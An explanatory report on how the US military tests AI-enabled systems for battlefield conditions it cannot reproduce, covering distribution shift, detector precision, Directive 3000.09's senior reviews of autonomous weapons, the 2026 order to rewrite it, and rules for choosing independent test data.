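# How Militaries Test AI for Conditions They Cannot Reproduce, and What Rivals Can Learn from the Tests

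## How militaries test weapons, and why a tested AI system can fail in the field

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out whether a weapon, vehicle or piece of software does what they need before troops depend on it. Testers fire the missile, fly the aircraft or run the program, measure what happens, and report to the officials who decide whether to keep developing the system, buy it in quantity or issue it to units. A growing share of these systems contain artificial intelligence, mostly machine learning, which is software that adjusts itself to a large set of examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, as older software did. An early American example is Project Maven, in which the Pentagon bought commercial image-recognition software to help analysts work through drone video.

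No test range can reproduce a war, and machine learning makes this old problem worse because a model can do well on inputs that resemble its training examples and badly on inputs that a person would consider almost the same. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in use and those in training or testing, and an *out-of-distribution* input is one unlike those in the training data. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Department of the Air Force, calls it a certainty that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. Rival governments also want to know how far a military's tests justify its confidence in its AI systems.

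### Who tests what, and in what order

The United States has published its testing rules more fully than other countries have. The company that builds an American system tests it first. The government office buying the system then oversees developmental testing, and a test organization outside the program tests it after that. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out that these groups' results are hard to combine because they test for different purposes and with different degrees of realism.

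Developmental testing is meant to find faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply. The Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) sets out the process in *DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020). Testers check a system against its specification and contract, trace failures to their causes, assess safety and reliability, and judge whether the system is ready for the next stage. Much of this happens in controlled conditions. A pass shows that the product matches what the government ordered.

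Operational testing checks whether the people who will use a system can do their mission with it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires testers to take a system built like the version that units will receive, give it to typical military users, and create realistic combat conditions, including jamming, cyberattack and enemy weapons where these apply. The builder's employees may take part only as far as they would in a real deployment, so they cannot give the system extra help during the test. Large programs must complete one such test, called initial operational test and evaluation, before full-rate production. Testers can also assess prototypes earlier, and they run follow-on tests when the system, its mission or the threat changes. A system can pass developmental testing and still fail operational testing if, for example, a detector meets every requirement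 in its contract but produces more false alarms than its operators can handle.

Verification and validation (V&V) is engineering work done alongside both stages. Verification checks that a system matches its specification, and validation checks that it suits its purpose. For machine learning, both checks also apply to the data. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes verifying a dataset as checking that it is correct, large enough and free of tampering, and validating it as checking that it covers the inputs and categories of the intended mission. A flawless set of desert photographs would pass verification but fail validation if the mission is in a forest.

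The National Academies committee described a strict sequence for testing aircraft. A design that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, one that passes moves on to operational testing, and one that fails there returns to developmental testing. The committee judged that this division, which had served the Air Force for some 70 years, does not work for AI. Developers retrain models repeatedly, and each retraining can invalidate earlier test results. The Pentagon's current rules therefore encourage testers to share test events and data across the stages, though they keep the separate operational test.

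The duties fell out as follows in the rules of 2020 and 2024.

| Who | Part in testing |
|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the system, tests it first and supplies data to the government |
| Program manager | Runs the purchase, pays for and carries out the test program, and sets up a joint team of testers, engineers and users |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Sets policy for developmental testing; approves the test strategies of certain major programs and gives an independent analysis of others |
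| Service operational test agency | Plans and runs operational tests; reports directly to the head of its service |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Monitors operational tests of the programs on an oversight list and reports on them independently |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) | Issues guidance on testing AI and coordinates common tools |

The program manager has a schedule and a budget to protect, which is a good reason to have someone else run the operational test. For programs on its list, DOT&E, whose staff the Pentagon has since cut, must by law approve the operational test plan in writing before the test starts and report to Congress before production goes beyond a low initial rate. The CDAO's listed duties are advisory. Under a separate rule, Directive 3000.09, senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons.

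These arrangements may soon change. In March 2026, the congressional auditor GAO reported that the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year. The 2020 instruction was still in force in February, when the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), on cyber testing, took effect under the instruction's authority.

### What a pass means for a learned model

A tester can read the rules in conventional software and work out which cases to try. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) distinguishes conventional systems, whose logic people code by hand, from AI-enabled systems, which derive their logic from patterns in training data. An image-recognition model may contain hundreds of millions of learned numbers, and most of them have no plain meaning that an engineer could use to predict how the model will handle a new picture.

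That undermines inferences about performance between test points, which nearly all testing relies on. If an aircraft handles well at 3,000 meters and at 6,000, engineers can assume that it handles well at 4,500. They can describe its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it works acceptably, by a few limits on altitude, speed and weather. They also know to expect trouble near the speed of sound, where physics predicts abrupt changes. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that for most learned models, no theory predicts where such changes occur. Bad results can appear in patches throughout the envelope, well away from its edges. Standard statistical test designs assume that performance varies smoothly between test points, so they tend to make a learned model look more predictable than it is.

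When a tested AI system behaves differently in the field, the cause is usually variation in its input data rather than randomness in the model. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) notes that most current models are deterministic once trained, so the same input gives the same output. Sensor noise, dropouts, faulty equipment and weather all change the input. These problems affect all sensing systems, but learned models differ in that nobody has a good theory of how they respond, and their failures are often sudden and strange. A tester may be unable to repeat a failure because nobody can recreate the exact pixels that caused it.

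So passing a test supports confidence in a system only within a defined scope, and doesn't show whether the system will work or fail outside it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by CDAO staff, defines assurance as grounds for confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope".

### Two averages

A little notation makes the condition exact. Let $x$ be an input, such as an image, and $y$ the correct answer, such as "target" or "not a target". The model $f$ turns $x$ into an answer $f(x)$, and the loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ is 1 when that answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. Let $P_{\text{test}}(x,y)$ be the probability that a given pair of input and correct answer comes up in the test, and $P_{\text{field}}(x,y)$ the probability that it comes up in use. The expected error rates are then

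$$R_{\text{test}} = \sum_{x,y} P_{\text{test}}(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y), \qquad R_{\text{field}} = \sum_{x,y} P_{\text{field}}(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

The model and the loss are the same in both. Only the weights differ, and subtracting one average from the other gives

$$R_{\text{field}} - R_{\text{test}} = \sum_{x,y} \big(P_{\text{field}}(x,y) - P_{\text{test}}(x,y)\big)\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

A model's average error is higher in the field than in the test when the kinds of cases it tends to get wrong are more common in the field. For example, a detector might err on 3% of images taken in clear air and 40% of images taken in fog. If 5% of the test images are foggy, its test error is about 4.9%. On a coast where 40% of the images are foggy, its error is 17.8%. If the detector were as accurate in fog as in clear air, the extra fog would not change its average error.

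If the test contained no fog, the measured error would be 3%, but the error on that coast could be anything from 1.8%, if the detector were perfect in fog, to 41.8%, if it were always wrong in fog. Testing ten thousand more clear-air images would estimate the 3% more precisely, but it would not narrow that range, because none of the images would show how the detector performs in fog.

### Three ways for conditions to shift

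The inputs can change while the right answer for each input stays the same, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift. For example, a detector that learned to recognize trucks from summer images of dry farmland might be used over snow. A human analyst would still label the trucks as trucks, but their contrast, shadows and outlines would be different.

Label shift occurs when targets become more or less common but targets and non-targets each look the same as before. For example, a detector might be tested on a range where half the vehicles are military and then used on a highway where almost all are civilian.

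The correct answer for a given input can change, which researchers call concept shift. Suppose engineers labeled a type of tank "hostile" because only the enemy owned it. If friendly troops then capture some and drive them, the tanks will look the same in pictures, and a model that reproduces its training labels perfectly will mark the friendly crews as enemies.

Military documents use these terms more loosely. The Department of Defense guidebook uses "model drift", "concept drift" and plain "drift" for performance that worsens as the surroundings change. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Developers need new images to handle snow, but for the captured tanks they need new labels or some other source of information about who is driving. A monitor that only compares recent images with old ones may not detect the problem with the tanks. A change in target frequency is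 the easiest to handle, since anyone who knows the new frequency can calculate the effect.

### The same detector, right 98% of the time and 32% of the time

Take a detector that finds 95% of targets and falsely flags 2% of non-targets. The first figure is its *recall*. An operator who hears an alarm cares more about its *precision*, the share of alarms that are right. If $\pi$ is the share of objects that are targets, then

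$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + 0.02\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose the testers show the detector 10,000 objects, half of them targets. It finds 4,750 of the 5,000 targets and falsely flags 100 of the 5,000 others. About 98% of its 4,850 alarms are right.

In the field, 1% of objects are targets. Among 10,000 objects, the detector now finds 95 of the 100 targets and falsely flags 198 of the 9,900 others, so only 32% of its 293 alarms are correct. The detector distinguishes targets from non-targets as well as before, but there are now far more non-targets that can trigger false alarms.

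The detector's overall error rate is lower in the field than in the test, even though its alarms go from nearly always right to usually wrong. It made 350 mistakes in the test (250 missed targets and 100 false alarms), an error rate of 3.5%, and makes 203 in the field, a rate of about 2%. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the similar example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack, which would be almost perfectly accurate but useless. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also cautions that technical measures of performance may not track performance in operations. Anyone reading a test result needs to know which measure it reports and how common targets were in the test.

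The lost precision is hard to recover. When targets make up only 1% of cases, the detector's false-flag rate would have to be about 99 times lower, or roughly 2 in 10,000, to match its precision in the test.

### Shifts that an opponent causes

Snow falls without regard to what a model finds difficult. An opponent can look for the difficult cases and produce them on purpose, and this changes the arithmetic. Let $A(x)$ be the set of appearances that an opponent can give to an object, with nets, paint, decoys or false signals. The error that matters is then no longer an average over whatever happens to come up. For each object it is the worst case within the opponent's reach:

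$$R_{\text{opponent}} = \sum_{x,y} P_{\text{field}}(x,y)\,\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(f(x'),y).$$

A pattern of stripes might make a detector miss a truck, yet appear by chance on only one object in 100,000. It would add a thousandth of a percentage point to the average error, and an ordinary test would almost certainly miss it. An opponent who discovered it could paint it on every truck. The guidebook therefore calls for both sampling, to estimate typical performance, and a deliberate search for the worst performance, in which each result guides the next attempt.

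Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 calls this sort of deception *evasion*. It also covers *data poisoning*, in which an attacker manipulates the data that developers or testers use. Poisoning can damage a system before it reaches the field, and if the attacker also manipulates the test data, the test may not reveal the damage.

Natural and deliberate shift sometimes overlap. Troops who start moving at night to hide from human observers also change the inputs of a detector they have never heard of. The guidebook lists an adversary's responses to friendly tactics among the ordinary causes of drift. Kapusta and colleagues treat inputs crafted to deceive a model as a separate problem. That seems right for testing, because past field data can show how troops have moved but not which deception an opponent is holding in reserve.

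### Why field conditions stay out of the test

Testing on field data would make tests more like the field, but secrecy and data rights make this difficult. Seif and colleagues note that the Pentagon may hold sensitive mission data that would help train a model but that it cannot share with the developer, while the developer may hold training and test data that the Pentagon has no right to use. An opponent also has good reason to hide its newest equipment and its wartime radio and radar settings until it needs them.

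Measuring how a system handles rare targets, or how often it makes rare mistakes, takes a lot of data. A test that copied the field in the example above would need 10,000 objects to include 100 targets, so testers have a sound reason to add more targets, even though this makes the measured precision misleading. To show with 95% confidence that a detector falsely flags fewer than 2 in 10,000 non-targets, testers would have to show it about 15,000 of them without a false alarm, all drawn independently from conditions like those in the field. Kapusta and colleagues concede that a test can need more data than anyone can feasibly collect.

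Some conditions are also too dangerous to reproduce. Testers cannot fire live missiles at a crewed aircraft to test its warning software, or fill a town with civilians to count how many of them a targeting aid mistakes for soldiers. Manual 5000.101 therefore provides for simulation of infrequent and dangerous conditions, and a simulator can run thousands of cases that could not be staged on a test range. But a learned model may depend on real-world details that the simulator's designers left out because no person would notice them. Testers have to compare the simulation with live results to find out, and the Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that the available methods cannot validate a simulation where live data are missing and the system's behavior may change abruptly.

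## What Directive 3000.09 demands before an autonomous weapon is approved

For most weapons, the officials who buy and test a system also judge whether its tests resembled war closely enough. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) requires that some autonomous weapons also get approval from top Pentagon officials, once before full development and again before units receive them. The directive took effect in January 2023, replacing a 2012 directive. It was still the latest public version in early December 2026, although President Trump had ordered an update by September.

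The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It never defines "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop" for every strike. The think tank CSIS made both points about the 2012 version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and they also hold for the 2023 version.

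### What the directive covers

The Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. The directive covers both lethal and nonlethal autonomous weapons, and it sets lighter rules for semi-autonomous ones. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually, for example with a laser. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems.

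The directive also does not cover anything that is not a weapon system. A model that picks out targets in satellite images for a bomber crew can fail on unfamiliar terrain just as a model inside a missile can, but only the missile could need senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would bring much of this software under the directive.

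### The standard, and what counts as failure

Under the directive, engineering checks (V&V), developmental and operational tests, training and doctrine must together give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The directive describes these adversaries as taking "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testers need not prepare for far-fetched ones. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for input. It must be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures.

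The Department of Defense defines failure as any loss of intended function or inability to perform as intended. Its list of causes includes coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Under this definition, a weapon has failed if a plywood missile launcher fools it or snow confuses it. Distribution shift therefore counts as a cause of failure whether the weather or the enemy produces it.

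Testers can't write a test for a situation nobody has anticipated, so for that part of the definition they need indirect evidence, such as whether the weapon breaks off an attack when its inputs make no sense and how fast engineers can correct it afterward.

The definition also limits how much safety the Pentagon must seek. Minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements, in which force hits people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive expressly does not require eliminating this risk by never firing the weapon. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, but lists setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability among the research priorities that the under secretary for research and engineering oversees.

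### Does an invented munition need senior review?

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose the Army wants one that searches a 20-by-20-kilometer area of desert for a certain type of mobile missile launcher. The munition carries a camera and an image-recognition model, and it attacks without human approval.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review and go through the ordinary approval process:

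- semi-autonomous weapons, which the military intends to use only against individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, provided that they fire only at objects, such as incoming missiles, and an operator can stop them;
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects and under an operator's supervision;
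- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of jamming.

The munition is lethal and does not serve a defensive purpose, so only the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons could apply. The Army could not claim that exemption by arguing that the commander selected the targets by drawing the square and naming the launcher type. The directive's glossary defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as one particular formation of tanks, and excludes a general class or a particular model. Just Security treats the exclusion as more doubtful than it is, but raises a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one.

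The Army could also avoid senior review by requiring an operator to approve each attack. The munition would then be semi-autonomous, even with the same airframe, camera and model. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can carry out an entire mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The exemption depends on both what the weapon can do and how the military intends to use it.

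The button also affects the test evidence. If operators reject nine out of ten of the model's false alarms, a test with operators will produce a tenth as many wrongful attacks as the model would alone. Those results would be poor evidence for removing the button later. Removing it would also end the exemption, which covers only weapons with no intended autonomous mode.

### The review before development

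If the Army keeps the munition autonomous, the first senior review comes before formal development, which for a major program starts at a decision point called Milestone B. Three officials must approve the munition: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and others supports them.

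No finished munition exists yet, so the reviewers examine a design and plans. They check that commanders will be able to exercise judgment over the munition's use, and that it will stay within its square and its time limit. They also check that its targeting method accounts for the risk to everything else in the square, such as civilian trucks, and that the design guards against failure, tampering and cyberattack. The Army must also have completed a preliminary legal review and planned how to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

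At this stage, the reviewers judge testing by the test plan, which has to cover realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do, to a standard that fits the harm a mistake could cause. They could reasonably turn down a plan to test only in clear air against launchers parked in the open. Adding dust, nets and decoys is cheaper before the Army builds the munition than afterward.

### The review before fielding

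The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary in the fielding review, and the other two reviewers stay the same. The Army can't skip this review by calling the munition a prototype, since fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however it was purchased.

By this stage, the Department of Defense requires the Army to have demonstrated that the controls, training and doctrine let people exercise judgment over the munition and use it lawfully. The protections must be in place, trained operators must be able to understand the controls, and a full legal review must be complete. The Army also needs a way to monitor changes in the munition's surroundings, data and use. Tests must have assessed performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram the munition quickly enough to correct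 unintended behavior. The reprogramming requirement is a sensible response to distribution shift because it allows for problems that the tests miss.

The directive requires the tests to "assess" performance, but sets no passing score. Suppose testers fly the munition past 300 civilian trucks, in independent trials, and it attacks none of them. They can then be 95% confident that it attacks fewer than about 1% of such trucks. But if the true rate were 1%, a munition that passed over 50 trucks during its search would have about a 40% chance of attacking one:

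$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.40.$$

Whether a perfect record over 300 trucks gives "sufficient confidence" depends on how many trucks use the roads in that square and how much risk three officials will accept. The 1% figure applies only to trucks and surroundings like those in the trials.

If the officials refuse approval, the Army cannot field the munition. Outsiders seldom learn what officials decide in such cases. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on reviews of particular weapons.

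### The waiver for urgent need

Any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need." The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require a review afterward. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping waivers.

The waiver removes only the senior reviews and their checklists. The requirements to test the weapon and review its legality appear in other parts of the directive, which the waiver does not cover. With a waiver, the munition would still have test results, but senior officials would not have had to decide whether those results were good enough.

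### Five changes that can void an approval

Suppose the officials approve the munition for use in the desert against one type of launcher, and the Army then wants a new version. The directive names five kinds of change that can put a modified weapon outside its earlier approval.

| What changes | Example for the munition |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | Engineers retrain the image-recognition model |
| Missions | The Army wants it to patrol a border for weeks instead of supporting a single raid |
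| Environments | Units will use it over snowy forest |
| Targets | The Army adds radar trucks to the target list |
| Expected countermeasures | Planners now expect heated, inflatable decoys |

A new version needs both reviews again if any of these "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, so that the version falls outside the scope of the approval. The directive gives no numerical threshold for "substantially differ", and one would be hard to choose for a retrained model. Suppose the old and new models each classify the same 10,000 test images as launcher or not launcher, and each gets 300 wrong, so the error rate stays at 3%. If they fail on the same 300 images, the retraining may have changed little. If their errors don't overlap, the models disagree on 600 images, including 300 that the approved model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong.

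A change of environment is also hard to measure. In the earlier fog example, the detector's error rate more than tripled on a foggier coast, even though the two coasts might look similar on a map. Testers could catch the difference by setting a limit on the error rate, but to apply it they would need data from the foggier coast, which they often lack.

Leaving out a numerical limit is reasonable because the five kinds of change have no common scale. A stripe of paint can matter more than a change of continent. A program manager could also trim each update to stay just under a fixed limit. The directive sets a good baseline by comparing a new version with the approved version rather than the previous one, so twenty small updates count together.

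A more serious weakness is that the decision on whether a weapon needs review starts with the service that wants it. The service submits its weapons for review, and the working group advises on whether one is necessary when someone from the service asks. Officials must document a finding that one of the four exemptions applies, but the Department of Defense does not require them to document a finding that a change was too small to matter, so there may be no record to check later.

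Whether the Army needs a new review also depends on how broadly officials worded the original approval. Approval for "arid and temperate land" would let the Army take the munition to many more places without a new review than approval for one kind of desert. Officials can prevent this by approving the munition only for the conditions that the tests covered.

The triggers refer to modified versions and variants, so it is also unclear whether the approval still stands if the opponent starts using heated decoys and nobody alters the munition. Commanders must use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval, and separate clauses call for monitoring and retesting, but none of these requirements automatically sends an unmodified munition back to the senior officials.

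This is harder in wartime, when software has to change quickly. Troops whose munitions keep diving at decoys will want a retrained model within days. The fielding review requires proof that engineers can reprogram the munition quickly, but if the new model differs substantially from the approved one, the approval no longer covers it and the Army needs two more senior reviews or a waiver.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

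The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set up the same basic process, with two senior reviews and a waiver, but it differed in ways that affect testing and approval.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing, training and doctrine | To "ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | To "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Opponents | Adaptive | Adaptive, and using realistic and practicable countermeasures |
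| Limits on each attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Exemption for defensive weapons | Any target except people; covers crewed sites and platforms | Objects only; also covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| New senior review after changes | No list of triggers | Five triggers |
| Extra evidence before fielding | None on monitoring or reprogramming | A monitoring regime and proof of rapid reprogramming |
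| Waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception, but a separate paragraph still requires legal review |

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, pointed out the first change. Read literally, "ensure" is the stricter word, because it let a reviewer in 2012 object that testing had left some doubt about a weapon. Under the 2023 directive, the reviewer has to argue that the doubt is too large.

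But no test can ensure performance. As the 300 trucks show, even a perfect record leaves some rate of wrongful attacks possible, and it covers only the conditions in the trials. An official who certified in 2012 that testing had ensured a weapon's performance would have been certifying something nobody could know. The new wording is also hard to read as a general retreat, because the 2023 directive's section on testing still uses the words "to ensure", and the revision added requirements on countermeasures, monitoring and reprogramming.

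The reply is right about what testing can do. But "sufficient" is only useful if someone decides how much confidence is enough, and the directive leaves reviewers to decide that case by case. A published minimum, even one that varied with the type of weapon, would have made the new wording easier to enforce.

Human Rights Watch found that the revision kept the structure and substance of the 2012 policy, including its ambiguous terms. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) also saw no major new limits on autonomous weapons, but they thought the new flow chart and working group had turned a vague process into one that a program office could follow.

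### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review of it. By early December the Pentagon had not released an updated directive. It may have finished one without publishing it, but outsiders can't know what that version would change.

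The memorandum does not list the changes the president wants. It tells national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The memorandum also orders standard testing methods for national security AI within 120 days, and plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

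Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected a week after the signing in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The United States could also lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an incident there. An opponent would then have a motive to cause one by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego asked Hegseth six questions, including whether the Pentagon had studied this threat and how the new directive would prevent friendly fire.

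About a week later, the senator had received no answer, according to *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* by the Washington news outlet NOTUS. A defense official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such rule, and senior reviews of autonomous weapons would hardly be necessary if it did. Horowitz, by then out of government, was less worried about the rewrite than Gallego was and expected the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could usefully write human judgment over the use of force into law.

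On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would turn the senior review from Pentagon policy into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If enacted, the bill would prevent a defense secretary from abolishing the review by issuing a new directive. It would also specify criteria for testing, verification and validation, require records of how weapons select targets, and create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository could give later reviewers evidence about conditions that the original tests missed.

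Much of the draft came from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Other Democrats also introduced bills, including one by Kirsten Gillibrand that would ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. The committee left out that ban, but its draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. That would restore the stronger wording of 2012, which set a requirement no tester can meet. The Pentagon had also proposed to cut DOT&E's budget by two-thirds.

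## How test data are chosen to represent the battlefield

Officials who approve a weapon rely on its test results, and for a machine-learning model those results depend on which images, recordings or radar returns the testers used. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, in effect since December 2024, sets the American rules for choosing test data in operational tests. It mainly addresses supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labeled with the right answers, and excludes generative AI.

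### Four datasets, and who may see them

The manual divides a program's data into four sets.

| Dataset | Use | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer fits the model to it | Developer, with access for testers |
| Validation | The developer uses it to check learning and adjust the model's settings | Developer, with access for testers |
| Test | Both sides measure the finished model on it | Developer and testers |
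| Independent test | Testers judge operational performance on it | Testers only |

Developers use the validation set to tune a model. Despite its name, it does not show that the model suits its mission, which is the purpose of validation in V&V.

The shared test set may come from the same population as the training data. Suppose a developer photographs missile launchers in one desert for a month and sets aside a random tenth of the pictures for testing. A model that does well on the test pictures has done more than memorize the training pictures, but both sets show the same launchers, sand and sunlight, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform in another desert.

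The independent test dataset is meant to fill that gap. It can't share any item with the other three sets. Testers must base it on existing scenarios, such as the Pentagon's planning scenarios for possible wars, and make it representative of real operations. They must also take account of the training data, include out-of-distribution samples, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. For the launcher-hunting munition in the earlier example, testers might combine desert scenes with images of launchers under nets in a snowy forest and frames from a failing camera. The manual sets no minimum share for out-of-distribution samples, so a few snow images would satisfy its wording.

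Testers have to keep this dataset from the developer, who could otherwise train a model to do well on those particular images. Even if the developer sees only the scores, choosing the version with the best score can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true error rate of 10%, and testers score them all on the same 400 images. If the versions make their errors independently, the luckiest one will appear to have an error rate of about 7%. The manual describes an independent dataset that grows over time, and adding new images also reduces this problem.

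Someone has to check that the secret test data don't overlap with the developer's data. The program manager therefore works with the test organizations to set up a *trusted agent*, who helps build and maintain the test datasets. The service's operational test agency works with the agent to identify data that the developer did not use for training, then holds those data back. The manual does not say who may serve as the agent or require the agent to be independent of the program manager, so the main safeguard is the test agency's involvement.

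The comparison also requires access to the developer's files, because without them testers can't tell whether an image is new to the model. Seif and colleagues described how data rights can block that access. According to the manual, testers should help write contracts that secure the training and validation data, the model and the details of how the developer trained it.

Two kinds of document record what the testers need to know. A *data card* describes where a dataset came from, how people collected and labeled it, what it is intended for, and what decisions could affect a model's performance. A data card for the desert photographs should show that they all came from one place in one month. A *model card* gives a model's intended uses and limitations, its scores under various relevant conditions, and how evaluators obtained those scores. The program's test strategy must include both kinds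 of card, and the detailed test plans must also identify which data are real and which are synthetic.

### Choosing conditions in combination

A test dataset can include snow, darkness and camouflage nets without containing a picture of a netted launcher in snow at night. Combinatorial testing is a systematic way to choose which combinations to include. The manual defines it as an attempt to test all possible interactions of a system's inputs, but testers usually cover only every pair or triple of settings because the number of full combinations grows too fast to test them all.

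Suppose the testers of the munition list four conditions with three settings each. There are 81 full combinations, but these nine tests include every possible pair of settings:

| Test | Terrain | Light | Weather | Launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desert | Day | Clear | In the open |
| 2 | Desert | Dusk | Fog | Under a net |
| 3 | Desert | Night | Rain | Beside a decoy |
| 4 | Forest | Day | Fog | Beside a decoy |
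| 5 | Forest | Dusk | Rain | In the open |
| 6 | Forest | Night | Clear | Under a net |
| 7 | Snow | Day | Rain | Under a net |
| 8 | Snow | Dusk | Clear | Beside a decoy |
| 9 | Snow | Night | Fog | In the open |

Testing only some combinations makes sense for ordinary software because, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) notes, a few interacting factors cause most of its failures. Learned models fail unpredictably, so there is less reason to expect this of them. The nine tests cover 36 of the 108 possible triples and leave out, for example, snow at night with a net. Each test also needs many pictures, since one success in a given setting proves very little about a model.

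The method also covers only the conditions that testers think to list. This table has no column for the camera's angle to the launcher, so a weakness at steep angles could go unnoticed in all nine tests.

### Comparing the test data with the training data

The operational test agency must define what makes a test adequate. The manual gives two kinds of measure as examples: how much the test data differ from the training data, and how closely the test data match the operational environment. It doesn't set a pass mark for either.

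Combinations of settings offer a simple way to calculate the first. Let $C_{\text{train}}$ be the set of pairs of settings that appear in the training data, and $C_{\text{test}}$ the set that appear in the test data. The share of test pairs that are new to the model is

$$\frac{|C_{\text{test}} \setminus C_{\text{train}}|}{|C_{\text{test}}|},$$

where the top line counts the pairs found in the test data but not in the training data. If the training pictures show desert by day, desert by night and forest by day, and the test pictures show desert by day, forest by day and forest by night, the share is one third. The model has seen forest and it has seen night, but never the two together.

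Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tried the measure on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. Its accuracy fell from 99% on upright digits to 75% at 30 degrees and 17% at 90 degrees. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it had a closed loop, how dense the writing was, and where a second network placed the image on a map of visual similarity. The network did much worse on images with a pair of features that had not appeared together in training. At 45 degrees, it got 18% of these images right, compared with 49% of the others.

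The method can help testers find difficult cases, but the same experiment shows the risk of treating the number it produces as a safety score. As the digits were rotated from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, while the share of pairs new to the network stayed between 5% and 10%. Only the reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell. At 90 degrees, the network got only 21% of images right even when all their pairs had appeared in training. When Cody and colleagues left out the map of visual similarity, they found no correlation between coverage and error, because the loop and density features hardly change when a digit is turned.

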